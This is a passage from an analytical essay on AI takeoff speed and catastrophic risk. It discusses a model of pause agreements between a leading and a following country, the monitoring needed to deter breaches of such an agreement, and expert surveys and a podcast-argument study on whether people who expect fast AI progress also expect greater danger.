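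*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Each month, copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap in capability, and at first it provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

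Slowing the leader can lower its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance that someone does. In the model, the cap on monthly risk and the age limit on models both have this effect. They slow the leader late in takeoff, which lets the follower catch up when both are highly capable. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly over takeoff.

An agreement between the two countries would remove this problem as long as both kept to it. But each would have an incentive to advance in secret, so each would need enough warning to respond. Because computing power keeps growing during a pause, the time to respond would shrink. After two years, a follower that broke the agreement could reach the leader's frozen level in 5.7 months, compared with 12 months at the start, even though the gap in capability is the same.

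As that time shrinks, deterring a breach requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, cooperation stops being worthwhile for both sides after 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides would extend this period to 25.5 months, while halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not work even at the start. These figures depend on assumed national interests and costs, so they illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how long a real agreement would last. For comparison, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause.

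When Gan modelled a single frontier, growth in computing power made a pause at the start of takeoff safer. With a rival, the same growth also makes the pause harder to keep. The AI Futures Project worries that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a remedy. A pause may therefore lead to a longer takeoff or only postpone a shorter one, depending on how the pause ends.

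### Whether people who expect speed also expect danger

Existing surveys do not compare experts' takeoff forecasts with their risk estimates, though they come close. If experts who expected a fast takeoff also gave higher estimates of risk, this might look like support for using duration as a proxy.

A survey in late 2023 drew responses from 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, about 15% of those invited. One question was which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". They were to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

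Faster progress was preferred by 38% of respondents, slower progress by 35%, and the current speed by 27%. Large changes were less popular, with 16% wanting much faster progress and 5% much slower. The question was about a choice of speed, but it was based on the assumption that all projects would change speed together, so respondents didn't have to consider rivals moving at a different speed. It also covered everything that affects humanity's future, so someone could prefer faster progress in the hope of medical advances and still think it raised alignment risk. And it covered only the five years after 2023, which might all fall before takeoff.

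The same survey included separate questions about takeoff and risk. Respondents gave a median 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of machines first matching them, and a median 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. These medians do not show whether the same people expected both the rapid change and the bad outcome.

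A smaller survey, from February 2026, does compare individual answers. The respondents were attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, and 59 of them agreed to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The median year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

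People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. If the 59 respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.48 to just above zero. The question about risk covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

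The date when AGI arrives is separate from the length of takeoff. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 may expect superintelligence a few months later or ten years later. In the argument for an early start, an early arrival date goes with a slower takeoff.

How people came to be in this group may also have distorted the correlation. If people work on AI safety either because they think AGI is near or because they think it is extremely dangerous, then attendees who expect AGI late would mostly be there because of the danger. This would partly hide any tendency for people who expect AGI sooner to see higher risk, so the correlation could be stronger among AI experts in general. On the other hand, the attendees read and discuss many of the same arguments. One critic of the survey guessed that the invited group represents only about 30% of the thinking on these subjects.

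*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines people's reasons instead of their estimates. Language models extracted arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, and human reviewers checked a sample. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When an optimistic argument contradicted a pessimistic one, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements were over forecasts or what causes what, and 11% were over values.

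The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Koçak and colleagues trace four of their other disagreements to this one. Across the podcast they studied, ten optimistic arguments relied on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and eleven pessimistic arguments relied on the claim that technology is outpacing human oversight. This is evidence that people use expectations about speed to argue about danger. However, podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the study does not assess whether their arguments are correct.

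Even a strong correlation between expected takeoff speed and estimated risk would not show that speed causes danger. Many respondents would presumably estimate a high risk because they think a fast takeoff leaves too little time. Their answers would show how popular this inference is, so using them as evidence for it would be circular. Other respondents might base both answers on another belief, such as that a simple core of intelligence would make takeoff fast and alignment hard. Others might already believe the danger is high, and find fast scenarios easier to believe because they can picture disaster in them.

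A survey could separate the two issues by first asking each person how likely catastrophe is if takeoff turns out to last one year, and how likely if it lasts five. It could then ask how much those chances would change if governments lengthened takeoff by a year. Someone with the beliefs in this section's first table would give a higher risk for the five-year takeoff but still expect the government slowdown to lower the risk.
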